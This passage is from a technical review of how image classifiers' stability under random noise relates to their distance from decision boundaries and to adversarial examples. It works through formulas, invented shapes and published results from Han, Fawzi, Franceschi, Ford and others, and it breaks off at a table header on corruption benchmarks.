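The new estimator is provably unbiased (its average over many runs is correct) and consistent (it converges to the true value as the number of copies grows). Neither property limits the error of a single run. Single runs of such estimators tend to underestimate the true value, because a few very large estimates pull the average up.

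Importance sampling draws noise from a distribution shifted towards the errors, then weights each error to correct for the shift. In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) use adversarial attacks to choose the shift. They report accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the method depends on the attack succeeding and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs.

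Errors can also lie in many separate directions, and a sampling distribution shifted towards some of them can miss the rest. Bai, Huang and colleagues study a scheme built on "dominating points", which are roughly the most likely error in each direction, in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) reports that there are a huge number of these points even for a digit classifier with two layers of 20 neurons. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a partial safeguard for control systems, drawing a fixed share of samples from the original distribution. This caps the weights, so one can put a high-confidence limit on the failure probability.

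### Formulas instead of samples

Han and colleagues replace most of the sampling with a formula that is exact for linear classifiers. Let gᵢ be the score of the predicted class minus the score of another class i, and let uᵢ be the vector of weights in that difference. Noise of scale σ changes gᵢ by a normal amount with standard deviation σ‖uᵢ‖. Dividing gives zᵢ = gᵢ/(σ‖uᵢ‖), which is the distance to the boundary with class i in units of σ. With two classes, the stability probability is Φ(z). With C classes, all C − 1 differences must stay positive at once:

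p(σ) = Φ_Σ(z₁, …, z_{C−1})

Here Φ_Σ is the multivariate normal distribution function, which gives the probability that several correlated normal variables all fall below their given values. The matrix Σ holds the cosines of the angles between the vectors uᵢ. Without Σ, the formula would count a noisy copy twice when it crosses two boundaries.

Suppose there are two other classes and both boundaries are one σ from the input. With only one of these boundaries, the stability probability would be 0.84. With both, it is 0.84², or 0.71, if they lie at right angles, 0.68 if they lie on opposite sides of the input, and 0.84 if they coincide. Φ_Σ has no known closed form in general, so software approximates it by sampling, but for CIFAR-10 the sampling is in 9 dimensions instead of 3,072.

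For a neural network, Han and colleagues first approximate each score difference by a linear function. Their Taylor estimator uses the value and gradient at the input. Their other estimator, MMSE (minimum mean squared error), averages the values and gradients over a few noisy copies of the input, so it linearises a noise-averaged version of the model. Five to ten copies were usually enough.

The Taylor estimator fails when the boundary curves within the range of the noise. Suppose the difference between two class scores is 0.2 at a CIFAR-10 image and has a gradient of length 1, but any perturbation also lowers it by 0.005 times the perturbation's squared length. At σ = 0.1 the squared length is about 30.7, so curvature lowers the difference by about 0.15 for nearly every noisy copy. The Taylor estimate is Φ(2), or 0.98, while the true stability probability is about 0.68. The averaged estimate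 is correct because it includes the 0.15 drop.

Averaging fails when the curvature is concentrated in a few directions, because the curvature's effect then varies from copy to copy. If the difference instead falls by 10 times the squared movement along a single direction perpendicular to the gradient, the true value is 0.79, while the averaged estimate is 0.84 and the Taylor estimate is still 0.98.

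Han and colleagues also derive error bounds for quadratic boundaries. These bounds multiply one curvature term for each of the other classes, so the bound for the Taylor estimator is zero if any one boundary is flat, however curved the rest are. That can't be right for three or more classes. The bounds correctly imply that error grows with noise and curvature, and the experiments are consistent with this. Both estimators were most accurate at small noise scales, and the averaged one stayed accurate over a wider range of scales for networks trained to have small gradients.

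They timed the estimators on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures with a ResNet-18 network at σ = 0.1, using one GPU:

| Estimator | One copy at a time | In batches |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, 10,000 copies | about 20 minutes | 35 seconds |
| Monte Carlo, 1,000 copies | 2 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Averaged model, 5 copies | 6 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Taylor | 2 seconds | under 1 second |

When the noisy copies are processed in batches, as is normal on a GPU, the Taylor formula is about 35 times faster than 10,000-copy sampling and the averaged model about 17 times faster. Processing the copies one at a time makes the formulas look hundreds of times faster. For checking whether an input is (0.7, σ)-stable, 1,000 copies are usually enough and take twice as long as the averaged model. Sampling also gives a known standard error, which the formulas lack. The formulas don't solve the rare-event problem either,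 since Han and colleagues checked them against 10,000-copy estimates, which cannot resolve probabilities much below one in 10,000.

### Is the classifier's own confidence good enough?

Most classifiers already output a number that resembles a stability probability. The softmax function converts the class scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and people often read the largest as the classifier's confidence. It requires no extra computation, so it would be a convenient substitute for the stability probability.

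Han and colleagues show why softmax confidence usually doesn't measure stability. Softmax confidence equals 1/(1 + Σ exp(−gᵢ)), where gᵢ is the predicted class's score minus the score of class i, and the sum is over the other classes. They found that the same expression approximates the multivariate normal function well after replacing gᵢ with zᵢ, which is gᵢ divided by σ and by the length of gᵢ's gradient. A large score difference protects a prediction only if the difference changes slowly as the input moves, and softmax ignores how fast it changes. Softmax also gives the same value at every noise scale.

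Han and colleagues used the averaged-model estimate to pick the 25 most stable and 25 least stable CIFAR-10 pictures in each class. They then trained a small network to tell the two groups apart from the pictures alone, and it classified 92 percent of held-out pictures correctly. When they formed the groups by softmax confidence instead, the accuracy was 58 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy was 74 percent for groups formed by stability and 55 percent for groups formed by confidence. Stable pictures tended to be bright, with the object standing out from the background, while high-confidence pictures had no such obvious visual pattern.

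This test is indirect because it measures how visible each grouping is, not how well confidence predicts stability. The CIFAR-10 result also rests on only 50 held-out pictures. But a direct comparison supports the same conclusion, since confidence and stability were not strongly correlated in an ordinarily trained network and only mildly correlated in the networks trained to be more robust.

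## How does stability under noise compare with distance to the decision boundary?

Bell and colleagues describe persistence as a sampling-based measurement similar to distance to the decision boundary. If the boundary is flat, each measurement determines the other. Otherwise, two inputs at the same distance from the boundary can differ in persistence by a factor of a hundred, or one can even have infinite persistence.

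### Flat boundaries

Take a two-class classifier with a flat boundary at distance r from the input x. Let u be the direction, of length 1, that leads from x straight to the boundary. A noisy copy is x + σz, where z is a list of n independent standard normal draws. The copy moves by σ(u·z) in the direction u, and u·z is a standard normal variable, as it is for any fixed direction. The copy keeps its class if it moves less than r in this direction, so

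p(σ) = P(u·z < r/σ) = Φ(r/σ)

The persistence is the noise scale at which this probability equals γ:

σ* = r / Φ⁻¹(γ)

Since Φ⁻¹(0.7) is 0.524, the 0.7-persistence is 1.91r. The 0.9-persistence is 0.78r, and the 0.99-persistence is 0.43r. The input dimension n does not appear in either formula.

If the boundary is flat, one stability measurement gives the margin, since r = σΦ⁻¹(p). For example, if 93 percent of noisy copies keep their class at σ = 0.1, the margin is 0.148. A second measurement at another noise scale tests whether the boundary is flat, because both must then give the same margin. The invented CIFAR-10 picture from the worked example fails this test, with five measurements that give margins of 0.12, 0.15, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.15. Passing the test would not prove the margin right, since every measurement could miss a thin spike of another class.

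With more than two classes, persistence also depends on how many boundaries are nearby. In a linear classifier with ten classes, each class has up to nine flat boundaries. The nearest, at distance r, limits the 0.7-persistence to at most 1.91r, and the others can only lower it. Even if all nine were at distance r, the chance of crossing any of them would be at most nine times the chance of crossing one, so the persistence is at least 0.55r. For 1,000 classes, the lower limit is 0.29r. Margin and persistence therefore stay within a small factor of each other for linear classifiers.

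Noise at the persistence scale is much longer than the margin. On CIFAR-10, where σ = 1.91r, it is typically 106 margins long, and 30 percent of noisy copies cross a flat boundary. Sutton and colleagues proved that random perturbations almost never cross a nearby flat boundary, but their theorem keeps the perturbation's length at a fixed multiple of the margin as n grows. A length of ten margins, for example, corresponds to σ = 0.18r, which puts the boundary 5.5 standard deviations away. They also analyse a model in which the margin shrinks towards zero as n grows and a random perturbation keeps a constant chance of crossing. Random noise has a substantial chance of crossing a flat boundary only if its length is roughly √n times the margin.

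### How flat is flat enough?

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* reports results for three support vector machines that allow a direct check of the flat-boundary formula. A support vector machine is a classifier whose boundary is flat in its basic form and curved in its polynomial forms. These three were trained to tell handwritten 4s from 5s in 784-pixel images scaled to a length of 1. For each, the paper reports the average margin and the average length at which random perturbations change the class 1 percent of the time. For a flat boundary, this length should be √784/Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 12.0 times the margin.

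| Classifier | Average margin | Noise length by the flat formula | Measured noise length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Quadratic | 0.19 | 2.29 | 2.15 |
| Cubic | 0.24 | 2.89 | 2.51 |

The formula is almost exact for the linear classifier and too high by 6 and 15 percent for the curved ones. Part of that error may come from the margin estimates, because the search used to find them can only overestimate.

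The √n ratio of Fawzi and colleagues concerns the distance to the boundary along a random line, in either direction. For a flat boundary this distance is r√n/|Z|, where r is the margin and Z is close to a standard normal variable. The median on CIFAR-10 is therefore about 82 margins, but a tenth of random lines reach the boundary within 34 margins and another tenth reach it only after more than 440. Random noise must therefore be "√n times" as long as the margin only to within an order of magnitude.

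The same reasoning gives their √(n/k) rule for an attacker confined to a random subspace of k dimensions. Only the part of u that lies in the subspace helps the attacker, and its length is typically √(k/n), so the attacker must typically move √(n/k) times the margin. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) proves that the chance of this part falling short of its typical length by more than t is at most 2exp(−t²n/2). For a random 31-dimensional subspace of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the typical length is 0.1 and the chance of a length below 0.05 is at most about 4 percent, so the attacker nearly always succeeds within 20 times the margin.

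For curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues need a limit on the curvature, which they define using balls. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary at that point and stays within one class. They keep the smaller of the two radii. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary, so it is 0 for a flat boundary and 1/R for a sphere of radius R. The √(n/k) rule then holds, with constants of 0.875 and 1.45 on either side, if

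κr ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (k/n)

The factor ζ is at least 1 and approaches 1 as k grows. The bounds contain similar correction factors and hold with high probability over the choice of subspace.

The ratio k/n appears because the attacker's path is long and runs mostly parallel to the boundary. A sphere of radius R bends by about s²/2R over a sideways distance s. If s = √(n/k)·r and the curvature is the largest the condition allows, the boundary bends by at most a tenth of the margin, which is too little to change the result much.

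For a single random direction (k = 1), the condition requires balls with a radius of at least 15,360 times the margin on CIFAR-10. If the margin is 0.5, the radius must be at least 7,680, while the longest diagonal of the space of valid CIFAR-10 images is only 55. The condition therefore requires the boundary to be practically flat across the entire image space.

Such small curvatures matter because their effects add up over thousands of dimensions. Suppose the boundary is a sphere of radius 1,000, and the margin and noise scale are both 0.5. The stability probability is 0.59 if the input lies inside the sphere and 0.96 if it lies outside, compared with 0.84 for a flat boundary. In three dimensions, this sphere would be almost indistinguishable from a plane over such short distances.

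### Are the boundaries of real networks flat enough?

Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(n/k) rule on four combinations of network and dataset, with 1,000 random pictures for each. They divided the distance an attacker needed within a random subspace by the distance the rule predicts. When the subspace had a quarter of the picture's dimensions, the average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.01. With 1 percent of the dimensions, it was between 1.04 and 1.10, although individual pictures varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for handwritten digits. But 1 percent of an ImageNet picture's dimensions is still about 1,500, so these results do not cover a single random direction, for which the curvature condition is strictest. They illustrate that case with one picture.

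They also plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries and found very little curvature except at junctions where the boundaries of different classes meet. The theorem allows such junctions because it limits only the curvature of the boundaries between pairs of classes. For one of the networks, the curvature in the slices was low enough to satisfy the condition with about a thousandth of the dimensions.

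Random slices can easily miss curvature that is confined to a few directions. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) examined the boundaries near natural images and found that they are almost flat along most directions but highly curved along a few, which are largely the same for different images. Since κ depends on the most curved direction anywhere, real networks may well violate the condition of Fawzi and colleagues even though they obey the √(n/k) rule. Random noise spreads over all directions, so its effect depends on the sum of the curvatures, which can stay small when only a few are large.

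In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested the rule by restricting a standard gradient-based attack to random subspaces. They plotted the share of misclassified pictures against the permitted length of the change. The curves differed with the number of dimensions k, but nearly coincided once the length was multiplied by √(k/n). This held for a ResNet-50 network on 10,000 ImageNet pictures and for smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits.

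If the attacker has a limit on the change to each pixel value instead of on the total length of the change, attack success depends on the limit multiplied by k/n. An attacker who controls a random 1 percent of the values then needs a limit 100 times as large, compared with 10 times under a limit on total length. Both scaling rules follow from a linear model, and Godfrey and colleagues take their results as support for the view that adversarial examples come from locally linear behaviour. They point out that the rules apply to random subspaces, and that an attacker can probably do better in a well-chosen one.

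Real boundaries also curve, which changes how often noise crosses them. Sutton and colleagues repeated their test of 2,000 random perturbations on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 784-pixel pictures of clothing. At ten times the length of the successful attack, each perturbation would have about a 1 in 400 chance of crossing a flat boundary, so at least one should succeed for 99 percent of the vulnerable pictures. In the median two-class problem, at least one did for only 57 percent. An overestimated margin cannot explain the difference, since a closer flat boundary would be easier to cross, so the boundary must bend away from many of these pictures. At five times the attack's length, a flat boundary predicts almost no successes, but at least one perturbation succeeded for 13 percent of pictures. Noise also succeeded more often than a flat boundary predicts on CIFAR-10.

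### Noise that is stronger in some directions

Gaussian noise can be stronger in some directions than in others. Its covariance matrix Σ describes how strongly each pixel varies and how the pixels vary together. The flat-boundary derivation still works if we replace σ with s = √(uᵀΣu), the standard deviation of the noise in the direction u. The stability probability is then Φ(r/s). If the noise is strong in directions that the classifier ignores and weak towards the boundary, the prediction can be very stable even when the margin is small.

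For this general case, Franceschi and colleagues proved bounds on their own measure, the smallest noise scaling, with the total variance of the noise fixed at 1. With ε = 0.3, which corresponds to γ = 0.7, the scaling lies between 0.64r/s and 4.4r/s, and it is exactly 1.91r/s for a flat boundary. If u has no special relation to the noise, s is typically about 1/√n, so the scaling again includes a factor of √n.

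They then extend the bounds to boundaries that are "locally approximately flat". The boundary may have any shape, including one with corners, as long as it stays between two parallel planes at distances (1 − t)r and (1 + t)r from the input. This suits modern networks, whose boundaries often consist of many flat pieces that meet at corners, whereas the curvature condition assumes a smooth boundary. For isotropic noise, the 0.7-persistence then lies between about 1.91(1 − t)r and 1.91(1 + t)r.

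The condition is less local than the word "locally" suggests, because the boundary has to stay between the planes throughout a ball large enough to hold nearly all the noise. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a typical length of 106 margins. With a margin of 0.5, the ball's radius is about 53, almost the full diagonal of the image space. Franceschi and colleagues note that their results still apply if the condition holds only with high probability, which is more likely to be true of a real network.

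Their experiments support the prediction for one deep network. They fitted a constant to a linear classifier for handwritten digits. For uniform noise in a Euclidean ball and ε = 1.5 percent, this constant gives a noise length of 0.51√n margins, close to the 0.46√n of the flat-boundary formula. They reused the constant for VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet pictures, and it accurately predicted the network's tolerance to several kinds of uniform noise. It also gave a good estimate of how coarsely a picture's colour values can be rounded before the class changes. Most of the 8,000 pictures in that test kept their class when each value was rounded to eight levels (3 bits).

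The results were less clear-cut in a test with uneven noise. For each of 30,000 ImageNet pictures, Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to the nearly white pixels, keeping its total variance the same. They predicted that 15 percent of copies would change class at a noise length between ½√n and 2√n margins. This was approximately right, but for pictures with many white pixels, the noise length could exceed the upper limit. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels are often part of the background, so the noise is not in a typical direction relative to the boundary.

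### Three shapes with the same margin

The two measures differ most clearly in simple shapes where both can be calculated. The three below are invented, and their values were calculated directly, not taken from a published experiment. In each, the input has 3,072 dimensions and a margin of 0.5.

| Shape | 0.7-persistence | Stability probability at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A flat boundary | 0.95 | almost 1 |
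| A ball of the input's own class, with another class everywhere outside | 0.009 | almost 0 |
| A narrow cone of another class, pointing at the input | infinite | almost 1 |

The flat boundary gives 1.91 × 0.5, or 0.95.

In the second shape, the input sits at the centre of a ball of radius 0.5. A noisy copy keeps its class only if the noise is shorter than 0.5. In 3,072 dimensions, 70 percent of noise vectors are shorter than 55.8σ, so the persistence is 0.5/55.8, or 0.009. This is about 106 times smaller than for the flat boundary, because nearly every direction leads out of the class within a distance of 0.5.

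In the third shape, everything belongs to the input's class except a cone that has its tip 0.5 from the input and widens away from it. At very large noise scales, the distance to the tip becomes negligible, so the share of copies that land in the cone approaches the share of directions that point into it. The share is lower at smaller scales, because the cone contains only some of the points it would contain if its tip were at the input. If fewer than 30 percent of directions point into the cone, the stability probability never falls to 0.7, so the persistence is infinite.

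The cone can be fairly wide and still contain few directions. In 3,072 dimensions, a cone with an angle of 45 degrees between its axis and its side contains fewer than one in 10⁴⁰⁰ of all directions. At 89 degrees, which would look almost like a flat wall in three dimensions, it contains only about 17 percent. An attacker who knows where the tip is needs a change of just over 0.5 in each case.

Infinite values also occurred in practice. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* reports no noise results for one type of support vector machine, because this classifier often assigns one class to small pockets of the input space and the other class to the rest. An input in the larger region can then withstand random noise of any strength.

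### What persistence reveals about the margin

A finite persistence σ* puts an upper limit on the margin. At noise level σ*, 30 percent of noisy copies have a different class. A copy can change class only if its noise vector is at least as long as the margin, so the margin can be no longer than the 70th percentile of noise vector lengths. On CIFAR-10 the margin is at most 55.8σ*, or roughly σ*√n, where n is the number of input dimensions. No tighter limit is possible in general, because the margin equals this limit when the class region is a ball centered on the input.

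For other shapes this upper limit is very loose. The flat boundary's persistence of 0.95 implies only that the margin is at most 53, nearly the full diagonal of the picture space, when it is actually 0.5. Persistence gives no lower limit on the margin, because a thin enough spike can come arbitrarily close to the input and hardly change the persistence.

Under unbounded Gaussian noise, a stability probability below 1 does not imply that an adversarial example is nearby, although Han and colleagues state generally that it does. A changed prediction shows only that another class exists at about the distance of that noisy copy, which is about 5.5 for σ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10. If the input's class occupies only a ball of radius 5.5 around it, more than half of the copies change class, but no perturbation shorter than 5.5 changes the prediction, and a perturbation of that size is far from slight. Further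 measurements are needed to determine whether errors under noise also imply closer errors in trained networks.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by confining the noise to the attacker's limit, so that any changed prediction is an adversarial example by definition. Such changes are meaningful but rare, because in high dimensions, noise that stays within the limit is usually too weak to cross a flat boundary, even one well inside the limit. Suppose the attacker may change a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 0.5, and a flat boundary lies 0.25 away. Gaussian noise that mostly stays within the limit has a standard deviation of about 0.009, so the boundary is 28 standard deviations away and random sampling will never find it. Noise strong enough to cross this boundary regularly has a length of 14 or more, far beyond the attacker's limit.

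### Which of the two should one measure?

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models each class of natural data as a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional input space. Under the standard definition, a classifier is robust at distance ε if it correctly classifies every point within ε of these surfaces. The largest possible ε is the smallest distance from the data to the decision boundary, so the input closest to the boundary determines the robustness of the whole classifier.

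This strictness follows from their assumption that an attacker may pick any natural input and change it by up to ε in any direction. They argue that the attacker has many options because the data surface has so few dimensions. Almost every direction in the input space leads off the surface, and a classifier that is right everywhere on the surface can still be wrong just off it. Their measure also gives a natural target for the boundary, which they call the decision axis and define as the set of points equally far from the two nearest classes.

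Distance to the decision boundary depends on how distance is measured, and a classifier can have the largest possible margin by one measure and a very small one by another. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider two classes that lie on spheres with the same centre. If the radii are 1 and 1.3 and there are about 3,000 dimensions, the best boundary for Euclidean distance is 0.15 from both spheres. The best boundary when the change to each coordinate is limited comes within 0.014 of the inner sphere in Euclidean distance.

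Bell and colleagues argue that a measure with no tolerance for exceptions leaves out most of what one might want to know. In high dimensions, natural data may lie extremely close to the decision boundary, as the prevalence of adversarial examples suggests. If nearly every input has a tiny margin, comparing margins shows little about how the inputs differ. A single thin spike of another class is enough to shrink a "hard" ball, which excludes other classes. A "soft" ball, which tolerates a small share of other classes, can keep its size despite the spike but still shrinks where the region is narrow.

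Persistence falls as the region around an input becomes narrow along more dimensions. For an input with 3,072 dimensions and a margin of 0.5, the 0.7-persistence is 0.48 between two parallel flat boundaries, each 0.5 from the input. It is 0.048 in a tube that closes in at distance 0.5 along 100 dimensions and is open along the rest, and 0.009 if the region closes in along all 3,072. The squared ratio of margin to persistence is about 1, 107 and 3,100 for these shapes, close to the number of dimensions along which each is narrow. For a single spike in an otherwise open region, it is close to 0. The margin and persistence together therefore give information about the region's shape that neither gives alone, which is a good reason to measure persistence as well as the margin, but not to replace one with the other.

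The obvious objection to Bell and colleagues is that an attacker looks for the spike. Han and colleagues say that adversarial examples are easier to find when a smaller share of the points around an input is correctly classified. This is true for random search, but not for an attacker who can calculate gradients. Sutton and colleagues prove that when the boundary is flat, a single gradient gives the direction of the smallest successful change, however few random perturbations would succeed. They call such an input "probabilistically stable" but "deterministically unstable", and warn that this combination is dangerous because the classifier seems to perform well in testing. Han and colleagues recommend average-case robustness for understanding and debugging models, and adversarial robustness for security.

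Gradient-based attacks can also miss the nearest error. If the class scores change smoothly around the input and give no sign of a thin spike of errors farther away, an attack may move towards a different boundary and overestimate the margin. Sampling can miss such a spike too, and only a proof that covers every perturbation up to a given length can rule it out.

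## Do errors under noise mean that adversarial examples are close?

Stability under noise does not rule out a nearby adversarial example, but if a classifier gets some noisy copies of a picture wrong, it may also get an input very close to the original wrong. Ford and colleagues argue that it usually does, and that adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect from a network's error rate under noise.

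Ford and colleagues begin with the linear classifier described earlier. At σ = 0.1, it gets 1 percent of noisy copies wrong, and its nearest error is only 0.23 away, although typical noise on a CIFAR-10 picture has a length of 5.54. The small size of successful attacks on a linear classifier therefore needs no special explanation. They set out to test whether neural networks behave the same way.

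### Comparing noise errors with the nearest error

For each test picture, they measured two quantities. The first is the noise scale at which the classifier gets 1 percent of noisy copies wrong, judged by the original picture's true class. This scale is the picture's 0.99-persistence if the classifier gets the original right and its error rate passes 1 percent only once. The second is the distance from the original to the nearest error they could find with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, while staying within a set distance of the original. For a linear classifier, the distance to the nearest error is 2.33 times the noise scale.

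They compared these quantities for five networks. Three classified CIFAR-10 images: one with ordinary training, one trained on images with Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.4, and one with adversarial training. The other two classified ImageNet images, one with ordinary training and one trained on noisy images. They included no adversarially trained ImageNet network because nobody had released a robust one.

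Most of the results were close to the linear prediction. Noise training and adversarial training both increased the noise scale and the distance to the nearest known error on average, but noise training had more effect on the noise scale and adversarial training had more effect on the distance. The adversarially trained network was furthest from the prediction. Its nearest known errors were farther away than its errors under noise implied, so judging it by noise alone would overstate its vulnerability.

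Each plotted point is the median of 50 pictures, so the agreement holds for groups, and individual pictures can deviate from it. The attack can only overestimate the distance to the nearest error, so the ordinary networks' nearest errors may be closer than the linear prediction, which would strengthen the main conclusion. For the adversarially trained network, part of the gap could come from the attack missing closer errors. The attack also stopped at a distance of 1, which is less than the linear prediction for any picture with a noise scale above 0.43. This limit can only have made the gap look smaller.

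The paper's examples give an idea of how much single pictures vary. For one CIFAR-10 picture, the network got 1.7 percent of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.05. A flat boundary would then be 0.106 away, and the attack found an error at 0.12. For another, the stated prediction was 0.081 and the attack found an error at 0.159. (The stated error rate of 0.21 percent would actually give 0.115, so it is probably a misprint for 2.1 percent.)

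For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1 percent of noisy copies as "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The predicted distance to that class was 0.246, and an attack targeting it succeeded at a distance of 0.189. An attack targeting any wrong class reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. A flat boundary at that distance would put 38 percent of noisy copies in the indri class, so either "indri" was also a very common error under noise or that boundary is far from flat.

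Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the errors they had found by adding noise to the first of these pictures. Each error was about 2.8 from the original, but their average was only 0.33 away, and the network still misclassified it. We would expect this if the errors lie beyond a single, nearly flat boundary. The movements parallel to the boundary differ from copy to copy and mostly cancel, while the small movement towards the boundary is common to all the errors and remains in the average.

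They also drew two-dimensional slices through the input space. In slices that contained an error from the attack, the boundary often looked like a straight line passing close to the picture. In a slice through the picture and two errors from noise, the boundary did not seem to come near the picture. The shortest path from the picture to the boundary is almost perpendicular to such a slice, so a drawing based only on noise errors can hide how close the boundary is.

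### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

These measurements concern five particular networks. Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for every classifier, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Suppose a classifier gets a share μ of a picture's noisy copies wrong at noise scale σ, where μ is less than one half. For any distance ε, the share of noisy copies that lie within ε of an error is at least

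Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

When ε is zero, this is just μ, the share of copies that are errors themselves. The formula reaches one half when ε equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error can be no larger than that:

median distance ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

If a classifier misclassifies 1 percent of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of all the copies are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99 percent are within 0.47.

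The median distance equals this limit if the error set is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Ford and colleagues compare the theorem to fencing off a field. Among fields of equal area, a circle has the shortest fence. It also gains the least area when each field grows outwards by the same small step, because the new strip runs along the fence. In the theorem, the probability that a noisy copy lands in a region takes the place of area, and a half-space gains the least.

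Other error sets with the same error rate are closer to the typical noisy copy. Suppose the errors lie behind two parallel flat boundaries on opposite sides of the picture, each with 0.5 percent of the noisy copies behind it. The total error rate is still 1 percent, but a noisy copy can reach an error in either direction, so the median distance to the nearest error falls from 0.23 to 0.19.

The inequality limits the distance from noisy copies to the error set, but not the distance from the original picture. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 picture and wrong everywhere else. At σ = 0.1, about 1 percent of noisy copies land farther than 5.71 from the picture and are therefore errors. A typical copy is 5.54 from the picture, so it is about 0.16 from an error, within the limit of 0.23. The picture itself is 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times as far as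 it would be from a flat boundary with the same error rate.

This example also helps explain why the half-space is the extreme case. The length of the noise has a standard deviation of 0.07, so the largest 1 percent of lengths begin only 0.16 above the median. Movement along one fixed direction has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its largest 1 percent begins 0.23 above the median. The distance from a noisy copy to a set of errors never varies more than movement along one fixed direction does, whatever the shape of the set.

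Ford and colleagues conclude that a nonzero error rate under noise logically implies small adversarial perturbations of noisy images. Their evidence for the original images is a comparison of noise scales with attack distances. If the boundary is flat, a typical noisy copy is as far from it as the original image, because noise is as likely to move a copy away from the boundary as towards it.

They tested the inequality on the same five networks by drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture and attacking every copy. The median distance to an error was close to the theoretical limit for all five. Adversarial training increased this distance on CIFAR-10, but mainly by reducing the error rate under noise. Distances this close to the limit are evidence against a shape like the ball, whose median distance would be about 30 percent below it. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because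 an attack that misses the nearest errors also pushes the estimates up towards the limit.

### How low would the error rate have to be?

The inequality implies that noisy pictures can be far from errors only if the error rate under noise is extremely low. For a median distance of 0.5 at σ = 0.1, the classifier can get at most about 3 in 10 million noisy copies wrong. A change of length 5 is almost invisible in an ImageNet photograph, but Ford and colleagues calculate that a distance of 5 at σ = 0.6 requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵, which is too low to confirm by plain sampling.

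Networks were nowhere near these rates, even after training on noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noise with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9 percent of its noisy training pictures correctly, but only 77.5 percent of noisy test pictures. An ordinary network reaches about 95 percent on test pictures without noise. The gap between training and test accuracy grew with the noise:

| Noise scale in training and testing | Accuracy on noisy training pictures | Accuracy on noisy test pictures |
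|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

The network had therefore learned to handle noise around its training images, but much of this ability did not carry over to new images. Ford and colleagues point out that the same is true of adversarial robustness.

The errors were spread across many test pictures, not confined to a few difficult ones. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40 percent of test pictures had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. If the boundaries are flat, each of those pictures has an error within a distance of 0.31.

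### Noise as a check on defences

Many published defences against adversarial examples have failed because they only made attacks harder to compute. Most attacks follow the network's gradient, so a defence that makes the gradient vanish or point in a useless direction can stop an attack without removing the errors. Errors under random noise can be measured without the gradient, so this kind of defence cannot hide them.

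Ford and colleagues tested several such defences for ImageNet, all of which other researchers had already broken. Some compressed the picture or reduced the number of colour levels, some tried to remove the perturbation, and one resized and padded the picture at random. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. The developers could have discovered the problem with this test, which takes little computation. In the conference version of the paper, Ford and colleagues propose test error under noise as a practical way to evaluate defences.

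The test is sensitive to changes in the margin if the boundary is nearly flat. Suppose a network misclassifies 1 percent of the noisy copies of an input, and a defence doubles the margin. At the same noise scale, the error rate should then fall to about 2 in a million. A claim that a defence greatly increases the margin is therefore suspicious if the error rate stays the same.

Poor accuracy under noise does not prove that a defense has failed, however. Ford and colleagues examined a well-known adversarially trained network for the MNIST digits that resisted small changes to every pixel but was less accurate under noise than an ordinary network. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2 percent of pictures correctly, compared with 96.9 percent for the ordinary network. With "pepper" noise, which corrupted a random fifth of the pixels, the figures were 27.5 and 81.4 percent.

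The network seems to have learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either black or white. Suppose the threshold is halfway between the two. An attacker who may change a pixel by at most 0.3 then cannot turn a fully black pixel white. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 has no such limit, and it pushes nearly 5 percent of fully black or white pixels across the threshold, so about 37 of the 784 pixels flip from one color to the other. The boundary is therefore far from flat, and errors under noise no longer reliably indicate how close adversarial examples are.

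The attacker's limit also differs here. Ford and colleagues' formulas use Euclidean distance, while this network was robust to attacks that limit the change to each pixel. A defence that fails the noise test could therefore still be useful against an attacker with a per-pixel limit.

Passing the test does not prove that a defence works, because noise can miss thin spikes of error. The test is best used to raise doubts about a defence that is said to make a model much more robust. Ford and colleagues go further and conclude that models will not be robust in the worst case until they are perfectly robust to random corruption. The MNIST network is a counterexample for attacks that limit the change to each pixel. Their argument is stronger for security in general, because an attacker who is free to submit noisy pictures can use the errors under noise without searching for a small perturbation.

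### Does the link extend to other kinds of corruption?

If noise errors and adversarial examples have a common cause, one might expect robust networks to handle fog or poor contrast better too. Ford and colleagues tested this on a benchmark with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The results for CIFAR-10 were mixed:

| Training | Average over corruptions | Shot noise | Strongest contrast change | Strongest fog |
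|---|---|---|---|---|
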